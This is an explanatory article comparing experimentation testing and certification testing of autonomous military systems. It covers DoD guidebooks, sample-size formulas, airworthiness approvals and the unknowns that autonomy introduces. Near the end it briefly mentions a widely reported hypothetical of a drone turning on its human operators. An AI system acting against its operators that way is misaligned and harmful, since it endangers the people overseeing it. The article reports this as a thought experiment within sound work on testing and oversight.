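# Experimentation testing and certification testing of autonomous military systems

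## What the two kinds of testing are

Experimentation testing and certification testing of autonomous military systems have different purposes. In experimentation testing, short for the American term "experimentation test and evaluation", testers run repeated experiments in conditions close to those of real operations, to discover behaviour that nobody has yet described and to inform later decisions. In certification testing, they check a defined system against requirements fixed beforehand, so that an authority can accept, approve or reject it. Most of the guidance is also American, and the central text is the US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (September 2025).

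### Autonomous systems

The Department of Defense, following a 2018 NASA briefing, defines an autonomous system as one that directs itself towards a goal and is self-sufficient enough to operate without outside control. The guidebook therefore does not cover automatic devices without complex rules, software that automates tasks on a vehicle with a human operator, or decision aids that never act physically.

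Autonomy also differs from artificial intelligence. Autonomy means that people have delegated a task to a machine, and AI is one means of carrying it out, so a system can be autonomous without any machine learning. The Department of Defense gives the example of a driverless ground vehicle that delivers cargo. Its vision software may have learned from data while its route planner follows hand-written rules. On clear roads the vehicle drives without oversight. When it detects a construction crew ahead, it pulls over and signals a control room. A remote operator takes it through the one-lane stretch, and then it resumes driving itself. Testers have to examine those handovers as well as the driving.

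Autonomous weapon systems are a narrower class. DoD Directive 3000.09, the binding US policy on them, defines them as weapons that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. The directive does not formally apply to unarmed systems such as the cargo vehicle, but the Department recommends the directive's testing principles for those too.

### From prototype to fielding

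A US weapon programme typically builds prototypes, develops one into a full design, produces a small first batch, and then moves to full-rate production and fielding, which is delivery to operational units. In *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, put the average time to a first usable capability at about 12 years across 79 major programmes. Quicker routes include a "middle tier" for rapid prototyping and fielding that allows five years, and GAO has found that the Department of Defense is using it more.

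Contractors and government testers both conduct developmental testing while engineers can still change the design, and engineers use the results to revise it before initial production. The government conducts operational testing later, before full-rate production, traditionally on units from the small first batch. It judges whether the system is effective and suitable in realistic conditions. "Effective" means roughly that typical users can accomplish their missions with the system, and "suitable" that they can keep it working in the field. Separate live-fire tests examine how well the system survives attack and how lethal it is. GAO notes that department policy also encourages developmental and operational testers to plan together and share data, which is called integrated testing.

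Some testing happens before a formal development programme exists. *Middle Tier of Acquisition (MTA)*, a reference page from the Pentagon's Defense Acquisition University, lists three ways to evaluate a prototype. A demonstration determines whether the prototype can do what it was built to do. An experiment uses the prototype to test a hypothesis. In red teaming, a group plays the adversary and looks for weaknesses. Teams often build prototypes only for the evaluation and then throw them away. A prototype that enters a major programme still needs developmental and operational testing, however many experiments it has been through.

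Experimentation and certification testing differ in purpose, whereas developmental and operational testing differ in stage, conditions and responsible organisation. The two distinctions do not coincide, so one team can do both experimentation and certification on the same vehicle at the same stage of a programme. A developmental test team may spend the morning confirming that the cargo vehicle brakes within its specified distance, which is certification testing, and the afternoon finding out how it reacts to a fallen tree, which is experimentation.

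### What "certification" can mean

US testers apply the word "certification", or the idea behind it, to several different acts, and an experiment relates differently to each.

One is the verification of a requirement. The requirement may come from a contract specification or from a capability document, which states what an armed service needs. According to DAU's *Policies and Guides Change Log*, a Joint Forces Requirement Process replaced the older system for producing capability documents in January 2026. The Department of Defense defines verification as assessing how well a system meets a specification requirement, and validation as assessing whether it meets the sponsor's operational need in the most realistic environment achievable. A system can pass verification and fail validation if the specification describes the need badly.

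Certification can also mean permission to operate safely. Before testers can fly new equipment, someone has to approve its installation and use on the aircraft that will carry it. In *Test Plan Author's Guide*, a handbook for the US Air Force's 412th Test Wing, Carlson, Liebmann and colleagues (2022) tell test planners to state any such flight certification requirements, including military flight releases and the operating limits of contractors' aircraft. The Department of Defense uses the word in a related sense, to mean showing compliance with safety standards and regulations. A flight release doesn't show that the autonomy performs its task well, but even an experiment meant to explore unknown behaviour in the air needs one first.

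Under task-based certification, the authority judges whether an autonomous system can perform a particular mission task in its intended environment, whereas older practice passed or failed each requirement separately. The Department of Defense compares this with the way human operators qualify, one task at a time as their training proceeds. The cargo vehicle might be approved for daytime deliveries on surfaced roads but not for night driving until a year later, if ever. If there is too little evidence that the system can be trusted with a task, the authority withholds the certificate for that task and leaves the others in place. The Department acknowledges that good scenarios and measures take time to devise, and that judging a task that involves complex decisions is partly subjective. It also expects the standards to change along with the technology and the test methods, so "fixed beforehand"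 has to mean fixed before a given round of testing, not for the life of the system.

Acts of certification all involve an authority that can refuse approval and a standard set before the evidence comes in, neither of which experimentation requires.

### The 2025 definition of experimentation testing

Section 5.3.2 of the Department of Defense guidebook (pages 124 to 127) defines experimentation test and evaluation as an iterative process of designing, running and analysing experiments in operationally relevant conditions to assess an autonomous system's early capabilities and limitations. Testers expose the system to a range of scenarios, including edge cases (one condition at an extreme) and corner cases (several extremes at once), to uncover unexpected behaviour and vulnerabilities and inform future development. The guidebook describes the method as "a process of discovery, exploring unknowns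 and informing future decisions". It is not meant for certification or for evaluating what is already known and, unlike traditional testing, does not aim to confirm specifications.

The Department considers the method particularly useful for systems with emergent behaviour, meaning system-wide patterns that are hard or impossible to predict from the components. It also accepts that requirements may be subject to change or may not exist when an experiment takes place.

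In a certification test of the cargo vehicle, the team might drive it at a barrier at a set speed on a dry road and check whether it stops within a distance specified beforehand. In an experiment, the team might send it towards a road crew whose hand signals contradict its map, without specifying a required response, and record what happens. Suppose the vehicle treats the flagger as an obstacle and stays there for an hour. It has not failed a requirement if none mentions hand signals, but the experimenters have found a problem that the programme will have to deal with.

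The guidebook does not specify which sense of "certification" it rules out. The word most likely means verification, because the guidebook then contrasts experimentation with confirming specifications. If so, an experiment still needs its safety approvals, and its findings may still help someone decide which tasks to approve later. The two kinds of testing also overlap more than the slogan about unknowns suggests. The same section recommends including nominal conditions, in which testers expect the system to behave normally, and lists "validation" among the things that experimental data should drive.

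The idea predates 2025. In November 2022, Carlson and colleagues added guidance on experimentation to the 412th Test Wing's handbook, and they ruled out more purposes for an experiment. They say an experiment is not meant to confirm a specification, a performance level, or operational effectiveness and suitability, so it does not answer the central question of operational testing either. They add that neither theory nor simulation predicts an experiment's result well, and that experimenters typically tolerate more risk than other testers, except risk to people.

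That passage opens with the words "Unlike T&E" (test and evaluation), as though experimentation were something else. The Department of Defense uses a single term for both, yet its glossary defines test and evaluation as a process that compares a system with requirements and specifications. Taken strictly, that definition excludes experimentation testing. The glossary cites the Defense Acquisition University's website for the entry, so the mismatch may come from borrowing a general definition.

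The difference shows up in the wording of test plans. Carlson and colleagues give each test an official verb. To "evaluate" is to assess effectiveness or capability, normally with a rating at the end, and they consider this verb rarely appropriate for an experiment. To "characterize" is to measure attributes of a system when the probable results are less well understood. One of their sample objectives is to evaluate a radar mode on an F-16 fighter and recommend whether it should proceed to operational testing. Another is to characterize the same mode's performance to help people building a simulation. The flying might be much alike in both tests, but only the evaluation ends in a recommendation.

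### Guidance, not a directive

The Department of Defense states in the opening pages of its guidebook that "this guidebook is not a directive". In the US system, policies require courses of action, while testing guidance is, according to GAO, generally not binding and therefore optional. In *Early and Developmental Test and Evaluation of AI-Enabled Systems*, a webinar on a related guidebook, Jordan and Sparrow (2025) also distinguished guidebooks from instructions and manuals, which set out what the department requires.

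The Department of Defense's *DoDI 5000.98* (2024), the instruction that now governs operational and live-fire testing, is binding. It establishes policy, assigns responsibilities and prescribes procedures. Section 5.3.2 does none of this, and it does not require any programme manager to run an experiment. According to GAO, as of March 2026 the department planned to revise its weapon-testing policies by the end of the year.

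The department has adopted the name Department of War since the guidebook came out. The new name appears on formal issuances such as the department's *Cyber Developmental Test and Evaluation* (2026) and on its *Autonomous Systems* page, where the office behind the guidebook traces its work on the subject to a workshop in 2015. The guidebook still carries the old name, but both names refer to the same institution.

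### The two kinds side by side

The table shows the two kinds of testing in pure form, but real programmes mix them. Directive 3000.09 requires testers of autonomous weapons both to verify that any AI is robust according to its design requirements and to analyse unanticipated emergent behaviour. Ordinary developmental testing also has an exploratory side. Carlson and colleagues cite a department instruction that requires developmental testers to stress a system in an operationally relevant environment and identify its limitations. They conclude that assessing a system's military usefulness is part of the testers' job even where no requirement mentions it.

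| | Experimentation testing | Certification testing |
|---|---|---|
| Question asked | What does the system do, and where does it stop doing it well? | Does this defined system meet these requirements? |
| State of the requirements | Loose, changing or absent | Settled before the test |
| Choice of conditions | Scenarios likely to reveal something new, open to revision as the team learns | Conditions that follow from the requirements and the intended use |
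| Criterion of success | The team can answer the experiment's question, even if the system performed badly | The system meets the stated criteria |
| Product | An account of the method, the answer and the lessons, often with advice on further research | A finding against each requirement or task, with the supporting data |
| Decision served | What to develop, try or consider buying next | Whether to accept, approve or reject the system for a stated use |

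## How testing against requirements reaches a verdict

A requirement in a specification sets a threshold. To verify that a system meets it, testers choose a measure, the conditions and the number of runs, agree on a rule for passing, run the test, and report the result to someone who can approve or refuse the system. *Test and Evaluation* (2024), by the Defense Science Board, a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, describes how engineers do this at several levels. They break the requirements for a whole system down into requirements for its subsystems and components, then verify the components, the subsystems and finally the assembled system. An invented requirement for an uncrewed patrol boat can show how the steps fit together.

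### From a requirement to a number of runs

Suppose the boat's specification requires it to avoid a collision in at least 90% of encounters in which a single powered vessel crosses from starboard at 10 to 20 knots, in daylight and in waves of up to 1.25 metres. The threshold is 90%, and the other details define the encounters it applies to. If the specification only required "safe navigation", testers would have no threshold to compare a result with.

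Next, the testers need a measure. They record the closest distance between the two hulls, so that they don't have to rely on actual collisions, and treat anything under 50 metres as a failure. That threshold is a judgement, and a different one could change the verdict. The Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), whose Pentagon office oversees operational testing, advises testers to record a continuous quantity where they can. DOT&E's *Appendices to the Test Science Roadmap* (2013) gives examples such as recording a missile's miss distance instead of hit or miss, and the time a chemical detector takes to respond instead of whether it responded within a minute. A count of passes treats clearances of 51 metres and 400 metres as the same result. The distances would show whether the boat usually has room to spare.

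Testers next decide how to handle each condition that might affect the outcome. According to DOT&E, they can vary it deliberately, hold it constant, or let it vary and record it. The choice depends on how much difference the condition is likely to make, how often it occurs in operations, and how hard it is to control. For the boat, the team might vary the other vessel's speed and angle, use the same vessel in every run, and record wind and glare. They should also mix up the order of the runs. If all the slow crossings happen on a calm morning and all the fast ones on a rough afternoon, the team won't be able to separate the effect of speed from the effect of the waves.

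The number of runs depends on how sure the buyer wants to be. Let R be the reliability the boat has to show, here 0.90, and let C be the confidence the buyer wants, say 0.80. If the boat's true chance of success in each run is exactly R, and the runs are independent, its chance of getting through n runs without a failure is R multiplied by itself n times, or Rⁿ. The buyer wants a boat that is no better than R to pass at most 1 − C of the time. Setting Rⁿ equal to 1 − C and solving for n gives

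n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

which testers round up to a whole number. For 90% reliability at 80% confidence the formula gives 15.3, so the boat has to complete 16 runs without a failure. For 99% reliability at 95% confidence it gives 298.1, so 299 runs. Most of that increase comes from the reliability figure, since 99% at the original 80% confidence already takes 161 runs. Roughly speaking, cutting the tolerated failure rate to a tenth multiplies the runs by ten.

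The 80% means a boat that only just fell short of 90% would fail the test at least 80% of the time. It does not mean that a boat which passes has an 80% chance of being good enough.

### The two decision risks

A test of limited length can pass a bad system or fail a good one. The formula controls only the risk of passing a bad one. The table shows how likely boats of different true reliability are to pass the 16-run test and a longer test that allows one failure in 29 runs. Both tests meet the standard of 90% reliability at 80% confidence.

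| True chance of avoiding collision | Passes 16 runs with no failures | Passes 29 runs with at most one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 3% | 1% |
| 90% | 19% | 20% |
| 95% | 44% | 57% |
| 99% | 85% | 97% |

A boat that avoids collision 95% of the time is clearly better than required, yet it fails the shorter test more often than it passes. The longer test passes good boats more often and protects almost as well against accepting bad ones, but it needs 13 more runs. The "power" of a test like this one is the chance that it correctly passes a system of some stated quality above the requirement. A test plan that gives only a confidence level leaves out the power.

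The testers' starting assumption determines who bears which risk. The boat's test assumes that the boat is not good enough unless the data show otherwise. DOT&E calls this a strict rejection test. It keeps the risk to the system's users fixed, so a programme manager worried about an undeserved failure has a reason to pay for more runs. A strict acceptance test assumes that the system meets its threshold unless the data clearly show otherwise. A few runs seldom provide clear evidence, so the programme manager can make the test easier to pass by cutting its budget.

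DOT&E's tutorial proposes strict rejection tests for safety thresholds, such as those for parachutes and body armour, and for critical requirements where a shortfall is unacceptable. The boat's collision requirement would need this kind of test. For most other requirements on a new system, the tutorial accepts a compromise in which the system passes if its measured result reaches the threshold. This rule is easier to explain to a programme office, but a pass no longer shows with the stated confidence that the system meets the requirement.

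A missile example from the same appendices shows how many firings it takes to control both risks. The missile should hit 80% of the time, and the testers want to distinguish it from one that hits only 70% of the time. Keeping each risk at about 20% takes 55 firings. Two approximate methods give 52 and 53. A fourth method, available in ordinary statistical software, gives 5, but with a 67% chance of failing a missile that meets the requirement. DOT&E warns that some software packages return an answer even when their assumptions do not hold.

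The rule for passing also has to stay the same once the runs begin. Suppose a boat whose true reliability is exactly 90% fails on its ninth run, and the programme restarts the count without changing anything. With three attempts at the 16-run test, the boat's chance of passing at least once rises from 19% to 46%. The final report might accurately show 16 clean runs but leave out the earlier failures.

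### What a pass covers

If the boat completes its 16 runs, the testers can report that this software version, on this hull and with these sensors, met the 90% requirement at 80% confidence in the encounters they tested, counting a clearance of 50 metres as success. The runs do not directly test whether the boat can avoid two vessels at once, operate in darkness or carry out a patrol. DOT&E likewise says of operational tests that a result above the threshold on one measure does not make a system "effective", because that judgement also depends on other measures and on the mission as a whole.

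Even the narrow finding depends on the requirement being testable and describing something the service still needs. The Defense Science Board found that years can pass between the setting of requirements and the final operational test. Adversaries improve in that time, so a system can meet its requirements and still disappoint in the operational test. Kessel Run, an Air Force programme that writes software for air operations centres, told the board that operational testers often measured its progress against old requirements that no longer matched what users wanted. For systems that use AI, the board wants requirements to specify which decisions the machine may make. The boat's requirement does not specify whether the boat may leave its patrol area to avoid the other vessel, so a boat that left the area at every encounter would pass.

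The configuration must also stay fixed. Under the formula, a boat with patched collision-avoidance software is a different boat, and the earlier runs count only if someone can show that the patch does not affect them. A new camera can also change a learned model's performance, with no change to the code, by altering the data the model receives. Kessel Run delivered new software every 3.3 hours on average across all its applications, which left no time for a separate verdict on each version, so it had the development environment certified instead of each application. That software was not safety-critical, however, and the Defense Science Board recommends that programmes separate safety-critical functions from the rest and test and certify those functions more intensively.

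Finally, the test conditions have to represent use. In a follow-on test of mine-detecting sonar on Virginia-class submarines, the average probability of detection was lower than in the initial operational test, but the two test minefields contained different mixtures of mines. DOT&E reports that when analysts separated the results by type of mine, they found no significant change in the bow sonar they were comparing. The mix of encounters could similarly give a boat a good score if it were tested mostly against slow, wide crossings. The trials also have to be independent. If the software is deterministic, replaying one identical encounter 16 times in simulation gives the team only one piece of evidence.

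These assumptions often hold well enough. The Defense Science Board gives the example of software that recognises major military vehicles, for which it judges today's testing generally adequate. The vehicles and sensors change slowly, training data exist for different environments, and testers can measure identification rates and false alarms. The board is much less comfortable with electronic warfare systems that adapt to an opponent in real time, because they can meet situations outside anything in their formal tests and keep changing after testing ends. For these systems it recommends tested limits on inputs and outputs, and a way of alerting operators to data unlike the training data. The boat falls between these two cases. Its software can stay fixed, but other mariners will not behave as the test plan prescribes, and there are far more possible encounters than any test programme could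 run.

### Airworthiness approval

The patrol boat's test covers one requirement in a specification. In airworthiness approval, a military authority weighs evidence on many criteria to decide whether an aircraft may fly, and the process ends in a signed document. The Department of Defense's *DoD Airworthiness Policy* (2024) defines airworthiness as the ability of a particular aircraft configuration to take off, fly and finish a flight safely within approved limits. Each military department has an airworthiness authority, at the level of a general, admiral or senior civilian official, and an engineering organisation that assesses aircraft independently. The office that manages the process must be independent enough of the acquisition programme to judge objectively. The Department of the Air Force's *Airworthiness* (2025) requires a completed assessment and an approval before an aircraft's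 first flight with the department, but commanders may conduct missions when there is no time for either.

Assessment starts from a "certification basis" agreed for each type of aircraft. According to a US Air Force bulletin, the basis lists the criteria that apply, the standard for each, the method of showing compliance, and any exemptions. Engineers derive it from the Department of Defense's *Airworthiness Certification Criteria*, a handbook of non-mandatory guidance for crewed and uncrewed aircraft.

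The evidence then goes into a compliance report. Under the US Air Force bulletin *Compliance Report* (2021), engineers take the criteria one at a time, cite the supporting data, down to the page or paragraph if possible, and answer yes or no to whether the system fully complies. If the answer is no, they have to explain why and describe the hazard from its source to its outcome. For an uncrewed aircraft that does not meet a criterion on what it does after losing its radio link, the hazard might be that the link fails, the aircraft holds its last heading, and it comes down among people outside the test range. The engineers also assign a risk code, recommend a restriction, such as flying only over an empty range and far from its edges, and give the lower code they expect once the restriction is in force.

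A failed criterion does not necessarily ground the aircraft, because the authority may issue an approval with restrictions once the appropriate official has accepted the remaining risk. The US Air Force's *Airworthiness Approvals* (2022) describes two main documents: a Military Type Certificate for designs that substantially comply with their certification basis, and a Military Flight Release, which carries restrictions and an expiry date or event, for designs that do not comply or do not yet comply. Flight tests of a developmental configuration need a release even if the basic aircraft already has a certificate. For an uncrewed aircraft, the approval covers the control station as well as the vehicle. The risk to aircrew may disappear, but Department of Defense policy still requires officials to identify and accept the risks to people on the ground, property and the environment.

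Airworthiness officials tie an approval to its evidence more explicitly than most test reports do. The approval lists the configurations it covers and the intended use of each. A change to the configuration, the use, the restrictions or the accepted risks requires a new approval, and the authority can withdraw an approval if it learns of a serious new risk. Some of this procedure may have changed since the US Air Force issued its bulletins, because it published a new airworthiness instruction in June 2025. The Air Force Test Center has since allowed some of its chief engineers to issue flight releases themselves for modifications that comply with the handbook.

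Assessors still have to judge how much evidence is enough. In its airworthiness standard for a category of often simple uncrewed aircraft, NATO (2014) aimed to require only the minimum needed to support an acceptable level of safety. It considered a purely traditional, prescriptive code unsuitable for such varied aircraft and chose a hybrid approach that gives designers more freedom. This makes the process cheaper and more flexible, but it demands more of assessors, who must decide whether an unfamiliar design deals with a hazard that has no prescribed solution.

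### Conventional tests also discover things

Certification testers also find problems they did not expect, as the record of conventional testing shows. The Defense Science Board describes rapid prototyping programmes that compressed the checking of components and subsystems, then suffered delays when later integration tests uncovered problems. In programmes for urgent needs, the requirements may be incomplete, which leaves developmental testers too little to verify against. The gaps often appear only when operational testers try the combined systems on a mission.

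Operational tests judge whether a system is effective and suitable, not only whether it meets its specifications. They usually have more complex designs than the boat's 16 runs. DOT&E's *Scientific Test and Analysis Techniques*, a guide to writing master test plans, advises that simple hypothesis tests are rarely the right basis for deciding the size of an operational test, though they do help in judging whether reliability testing is adequate. It calls for screening experiments, which identify the conditions that matter most, and sequential experiments, in which earlier results shape later ones.

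DOT&E's training material gives other examples of testing, much of which resembles experimentation. For a guided rocket required to land within two metres of its target, testers want to know in which parts of its operating range it meets that requirement. Live-fire testers check armoured vehicles for unexpected vulnerabilities. For space systems, testers assess capabilities and limitations instead of supporting a production decision, so there may be no accept-or-reject verdict.

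The Defense Science Board goes further and holds that good testing should produce learning throughout. It criticises recent hypersonic missile programmes for replacing gradual, structured "test-to-learn" testing of components and subsystems with full-scale tests of complete missiles, most of which failed. It also complains that the department does not count what engineers learn before a formal programme begins as part of test and evaluation, and so loses some of the benefit. It recommends testing continuously, from early technology work through to training and operations. That plan has no separate category for experimentation testing, and on this view a sharp boundary between experimentation and certification testing could do harm if it encouraged programmes to leave experimental data unused.

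The 2025 guidebook's claim that experimentation is not for evaluating "what is already known" is therefore the weak part of the contrast between experimentation and testing. The patrol boat's testers know the question and have committed to a way of answering it, but they need the 16 runs to find out whether the boat will pass.

That commitment still separates the two kinds of testing. Suppose that after ten runs the boat's testers notice that it turns late when the sun is low, and they move the remaining six runs to sunset. They will probably learn more about the boat, but because they changed the conditions in response to the results, even six more successes would not support the original claim of 90% reliability at 80% confidence. To make that claim, they would have to go back and finish the test they planned. An experimenter could make the same change freely, because following up surprises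 is part of the job. Statisticians can allow for some changes during a test, as they do in sequential designs, but only if they write the rules for those changes into the plan beforehand.

The commitment also affects which unexpected problems testers find, and when. Verification testers choose conditions that follow from the requirement, so they find a problem outside those conditions only by accident or when another system exposes it. The integration failures that the board describes appeared late and caused delays because the earlier planned checks had been cut short. More thorough verification might have caught many of them without any experiment. It would not have helped with behaviour that no requirement describes. The board's advice on AI does not solve that problem, because the board recommends requirements that define the decisions a machine may make, and someone can write those only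 after finding out what decisions the machine will face.

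## Why autonomy leaves unknowns that requirements miss

Testers can plan tests for the unknowns they are aware of. The patrol boat's team knows that it has never run the boat at night, so it can schedule night runs, choose a measure and set a threshold. It cannot plan a test for a gap that nobody has thought of, and the missing rule about leaving the patrol area is such a gap until somebody notices it. Crewed systems have these gaps too, but the case for experimentation testing depends on autonomy adding many more, and there are several reasons to expect that it does.

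### No operator to notice and compensate

The Department of Defense describes a human operator as an independent layer of safety. Removing the operator shifts responsibility from the user to the designer, the developer and the tester. Operators spend years learning to avoid hazards, and much of what they know was never written into a requirements document, because the people planning a system's use can normally leave out whatever a trained person would infer. A coxswain doesn't need to be told not to open the throttle while tied to another boat, but for an autonomous boat somebody has to think of that instruction and include it in some form.

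Tate and Sparrow (2018), researchers at the non-profit Institute for Defense Analyses, which does research for the US government, use a rifle in *Acquisition Challenges of Autonomous Systems* to show how much a specification leaves to people. A rifle's safety certification covers whether it might explode in the user's face, cause burns in normal use, or fire somewhere other than where it points. It does not cover shooting at friendly troops, which armies prevent by screening and training soldiers. With an autonomous weapon, designers have to prevent this and testers have to produce evidence that they succeeded. Tate and Sparrow call a requirement that something must never happen a "negative requirement". A marksman can show that they are able to hit a six-inch target at 400 metres by hitting one, but no number of test runs can prove that a weapon will never fire on a civilian.

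In practice, authorities ask for reasonable confidence rather than proof, but testing alone can't supply much of even that. By the formula behind the boat's 16 runs, showing with 95% confidence that failures happen less than once in a million runs takes about three million runs without a failure. Sparrow, Tate and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems*, point out that the armed forces already accept explosives on limits of one in a million or one in ten million, which they establish by analysis because testing would be infeasible. Such analysis works best when engineers know how the explosive might go off. Tate and Sparrow argue that for complex autonomy, a programme needs evidence that even the catastrophic risks nobody has identified are extremely rare, whereas ordinary defence risk management deals with risks already identified.

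### Requirements that do not pin down behaviour

Better requirements would close some of these gaps, but they are hard to write. The Department of Defense gives the example of engineers who want a robot arm to avoid nearby objects while it picks up a tool. If they write that the arm shall not contact objects, they have forbidden it to grasp the tool. If they list the objects it must avoid, the arm may hit unlisted objects that turn up later. They may also delete the behaviour as untestable, which leaves the designer with a vague aim and the testers with nothing to check.

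The Department blames incomplete requirements partly on systems engineers who lack expertise in autonomy. A programme can hire engineers who have it, but the rest of the problem is harder to solve. An autonomous system is built to choose actions, and the right action in one situation can be wrong in the next. A complete requirement would therefore have to list the available actions and the circumstances in which each is correct. Nobody has that information at the start of a programme, because the details of what the system will encounter are still unknown.

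### Learned components and untested cases

Testers of ordinary equipment don't try every situation either. They use physics to predict how it will perform in the situations they leave out. Tate and Sparrow give the example of a car tyre, which has to grip on many surfaces, in many temperatures, wet and dry, on straight roads and bends. Engineers test a small set of well-chosen combinations and infer the rest. The inference holds if they know which factors matter, there are not too many of them, performance changes smoothly between the tested points, and the engineers know beforehand where it changes sharply. A region of sharp change is called a performance boundary. For a tyre, an obvious place to look for one is around freezing point.

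Testers have much less basis for predicting how a learned component will behave in untested cases. Its behaviour depends on patterns in the training data as well as on the code, and there may be no physical model that predicts its output. The Department of Defense imagines a vehicle whose vision software has learned to treat a certain shade of red as a stop sign, whatever the shape. The vehicle would stop correctly at every sign on the test course, in any weather and at any speed. Testers would discover the mistake only if something else of that red appeared on the route, and they probably did not choose to vary the colour of other objects.

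A failure of this kind is also hard to explain after testers have seen it. If a system sometimes gives no warning of a certain threat, according to Tate and Sparrow, the sensor may have missed the threat, the perception software may have misidentified it, the reasoning software may have judged it unimportant, or the system may have chosen not to report it. Engineers of traditional systems often start from a dangerous state and work backwards to the conditions that could produce it. They generally can't work backwards through a deep neural network, because they can't characterise the inputs that lead to a given output.

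### How many combinations there are

The operating conditions of a system are the combinations of environment, task, threat and teammates it may meet in use. Coverage is the part of those conditions in which testers understand the system's behaviour. Suppose the patrol boat's team picks twenty factors and allows each only three levels, such as a calm, moderate or rough sea. That gives 3²⁰ combinations, or about 3.5 billion, and a simulator that finished one every second would need about 110 years to run them all. Twenty is a reasonable number of factors, since the Department of Defense lists ten for weather alone, not counting terrain, background clutter, adversaries and teammates. It estimates the total for an autonomous system at billions to trillions of combinations.

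Testers can handle a number this large if each factor acts separately from the others, because a standard statistical design with 81 runs can then estimate the effects of all twenty. Failures that need several conditions at once are harder to find. If the boat misjudges a crossing only in low sun, with a following sea, a fast vessel and a full fuel tank, the failure affects one combination in 81, and a design that assumes separate effects may not reveal it.

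Random runs are also poor at finding rare failures. When a failure occurs in 1 run in 100, the chance that 16 independent runs all miss it is 0.99¹⁶, or about 85%. The boat's 16-run demonstration is still sound, because its requirement tolerates a failure in one encounter out of ten. But 16 clean runs give a programme manager little evidence that the boat has no undiscovered failures.

Even "1 run in 100" assumes that the runs resemble real use. Sparrow and colleagues doubt that anyone could draw such a sample, because the distribution of situations an autonomous system will face is likely to be unknown, even without an enemy. An enemy that noticed how a rare test condition affects the boat could make that condition common in war. Sparrow and colleagues conclude that testers need efficient ways to search for problems, because sampling evenly will not find them.

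### Interaction and emergent behaviour

The example so far treats the boat as a single system with one other vessel nearby, but in use its components also interact with one another, with other machines and with people. The Department of Defense warns that a delay or noise in one component can escalate through the later stages of a decision, so that an integrated system fails even though every part works. On an underwater vehicle, acoustic communications might interfere with the sonar. Tate and Sparrow use the first aircraft autopilots to illustrate interaction with people. Engineers found it fairly easy to make a device hold a heading and an altitude, but much harder to work out how pilots and autopilots could share an aircraft without occasionally crashing it.

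Some of these interactions produce emergent behaviour, a pattern in the whole that is hard to predict from the parts and can appear even when none of them is faulty. Tate and Sparrow's examples include gridlock, which arises from the behaviour of individual drivers, and two people on a satellite call who keep starting and stopping at the same moment because the delay on the line combines with normal habits of speech.

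People also use "emergent behaviour" loosely for any surprise, which hides differences that matter to testers. In an ordinary bug, a component does not do what its designers intended, as when code reads feet as metres. With a poor specification, the component does what its designers intended, but they intended the wrong thing or left out a case, like the engineers who listed the objects for the robot arm. In strictly emergent behaviour, each component does what its designers intended, and the trouble appears only when the components interact. Suppose three patrol boats meet in open water, each with a sound rule to give way to any vessel on its starboard side and wait until the way is clear. If they arrive from three directions so that each has another boat to starboard, all three wait indefinitely. Each boat could have passed a test against a single crossing vessel.

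The boundary is not sharp. An engineer could fairly call the standoff a gap in the specification, because a tie-breaking rule would end it. Anyone who has seen the standoff once can predict it the next time, so whether it is "hard to predict" depends partly on what the engineers already know. The distinction still helps testers decide where to look, because component tests can expose many bugs but only a test with several boats will produce the standoff.

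Fielding many machines with the same design and training brings another danger. Sparrow and colleagues note that such machines are likely to fail in the same way, and possibly at the same time across a whole force. Human crews, by contrast, seldom all make the same mistake.

### Missions and software that change

Test results can also become outdated when a system is used in new ways or new places. The GBU-12 is a laser-guided bomb built for static targets such as buildings, but US aircrews developed techniques for hitting moving vehicles with it. The Department of Defense expects commanders to want similar adaptations from autonomous systems, but these have no crew to invent and try them, so testers must do most of the work of showing that a new use is safe. A surveillance aircraft that navigates by GPS may have to operate in a war where the enemy jams GPS. A ground vehicle built for marked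 American roads may have to drive on the left in Britain, or on roads with no markings.

Some systems may keep learning in service, although this is not yet widespread. Test results describe such a system only as it was when tested. In the Department's example, a vehicle gets stuck on fallen branches and teaches itself to avoid brown surfaces, which could seriously handicap it on other brown terrain. A system can also lose its training for rare but important situations, because everyday use never refreshes it.

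### The argument for experimentation, 1989 to 2018

In 1989 the Air Force Studies Board described much of this problem with the term "unprecedented system", meaning one that depends on a new technology, a new architecture or a new team of buyers and developers, in contrast to one with consistent and well-understood requirements. Weiss, Roberts and Cross applied the idea to unmanned vehicles in *The System Engineering and Test (TSET) Approach for Unprecedented Systems* (2009). They wanted testers to help discover what a system can do, not limited to a pass or fail verdict, through campaigns of experiments in which the technology and the ways of using it develop together. Their historical model was American air power in the 1930s, when development centres shared sites with training and test facilities. Their immediate worry was that forces would soon combine unmanned vehicles from different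 contractors, and no one knew how these would perform together.

Weiss and colleagues' main example was the Predator drone, which went from concept to deployment in less than 30 months. An official evaluation found it not operationally effective or suitable, yet it was in high demand because it could transmit live video. They think that experiments before production might have prevented many of its early faults and perhaps got it through the evaluation, but this is a guess. The case is better evidence that a system can fall short of its criteria and still have a use that the criteria undervalued. The Predator also came out of a technology demonstration programme, and Weiss and colleagues did not count demonstrations as discovery.

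At a workshop at Fort Hood in August 2009, military testers named 14 challenges in testing unmanned and autonomous systems, according to *Unmanned and Autonomous Systems of Systems Test and Evaluation* (Ferreira, Valerdi and colleagues, 2010). The challenges included "undesirable emergent behavior," inexperienced testers and too much data.

In 2018, Tate and Sparrow contrasted developing autonomous systems with building a bridge. Before construction starts, engineers have a very good idea of the load the bridge will carry, so they only need to test whether the builders followed the design. No comparable science let developers predict how well an autonomous system would perform from its algorithm, training data and decision logic. Developers would therefore have to experiment, both to find a design that worked and to establish that people could depend on it.

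This is awkward for US programmes, which try to finish developing the technology before a decision point called Milestone B so that the engineering phase afterwards can keep to a predictable cost and schedule. Tate and Sparrow expected autonomy to push experimentation well into that later phase, where managers and testers were poorly equipped for it. Sparrow and colleagues, writing for the Pentagon's developmental testing office, agreed that systems which share decisions with people would need much more discovery during development than is "common (or desirable) in a traditional program". They saw this extra discovery as a drawback, and would presumably have preferred to use a predictive science of autonomy if one had existed.

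### Surprises in military trials

Good evidence from actual trials is scarcer than argument. The best-known story, in which a drone turned on people, came from a "thought experiment", as Demarest (2023) reported in *Air Force official’s musings on rogue drone targeting humans go viral*, but three later incidents did happen.

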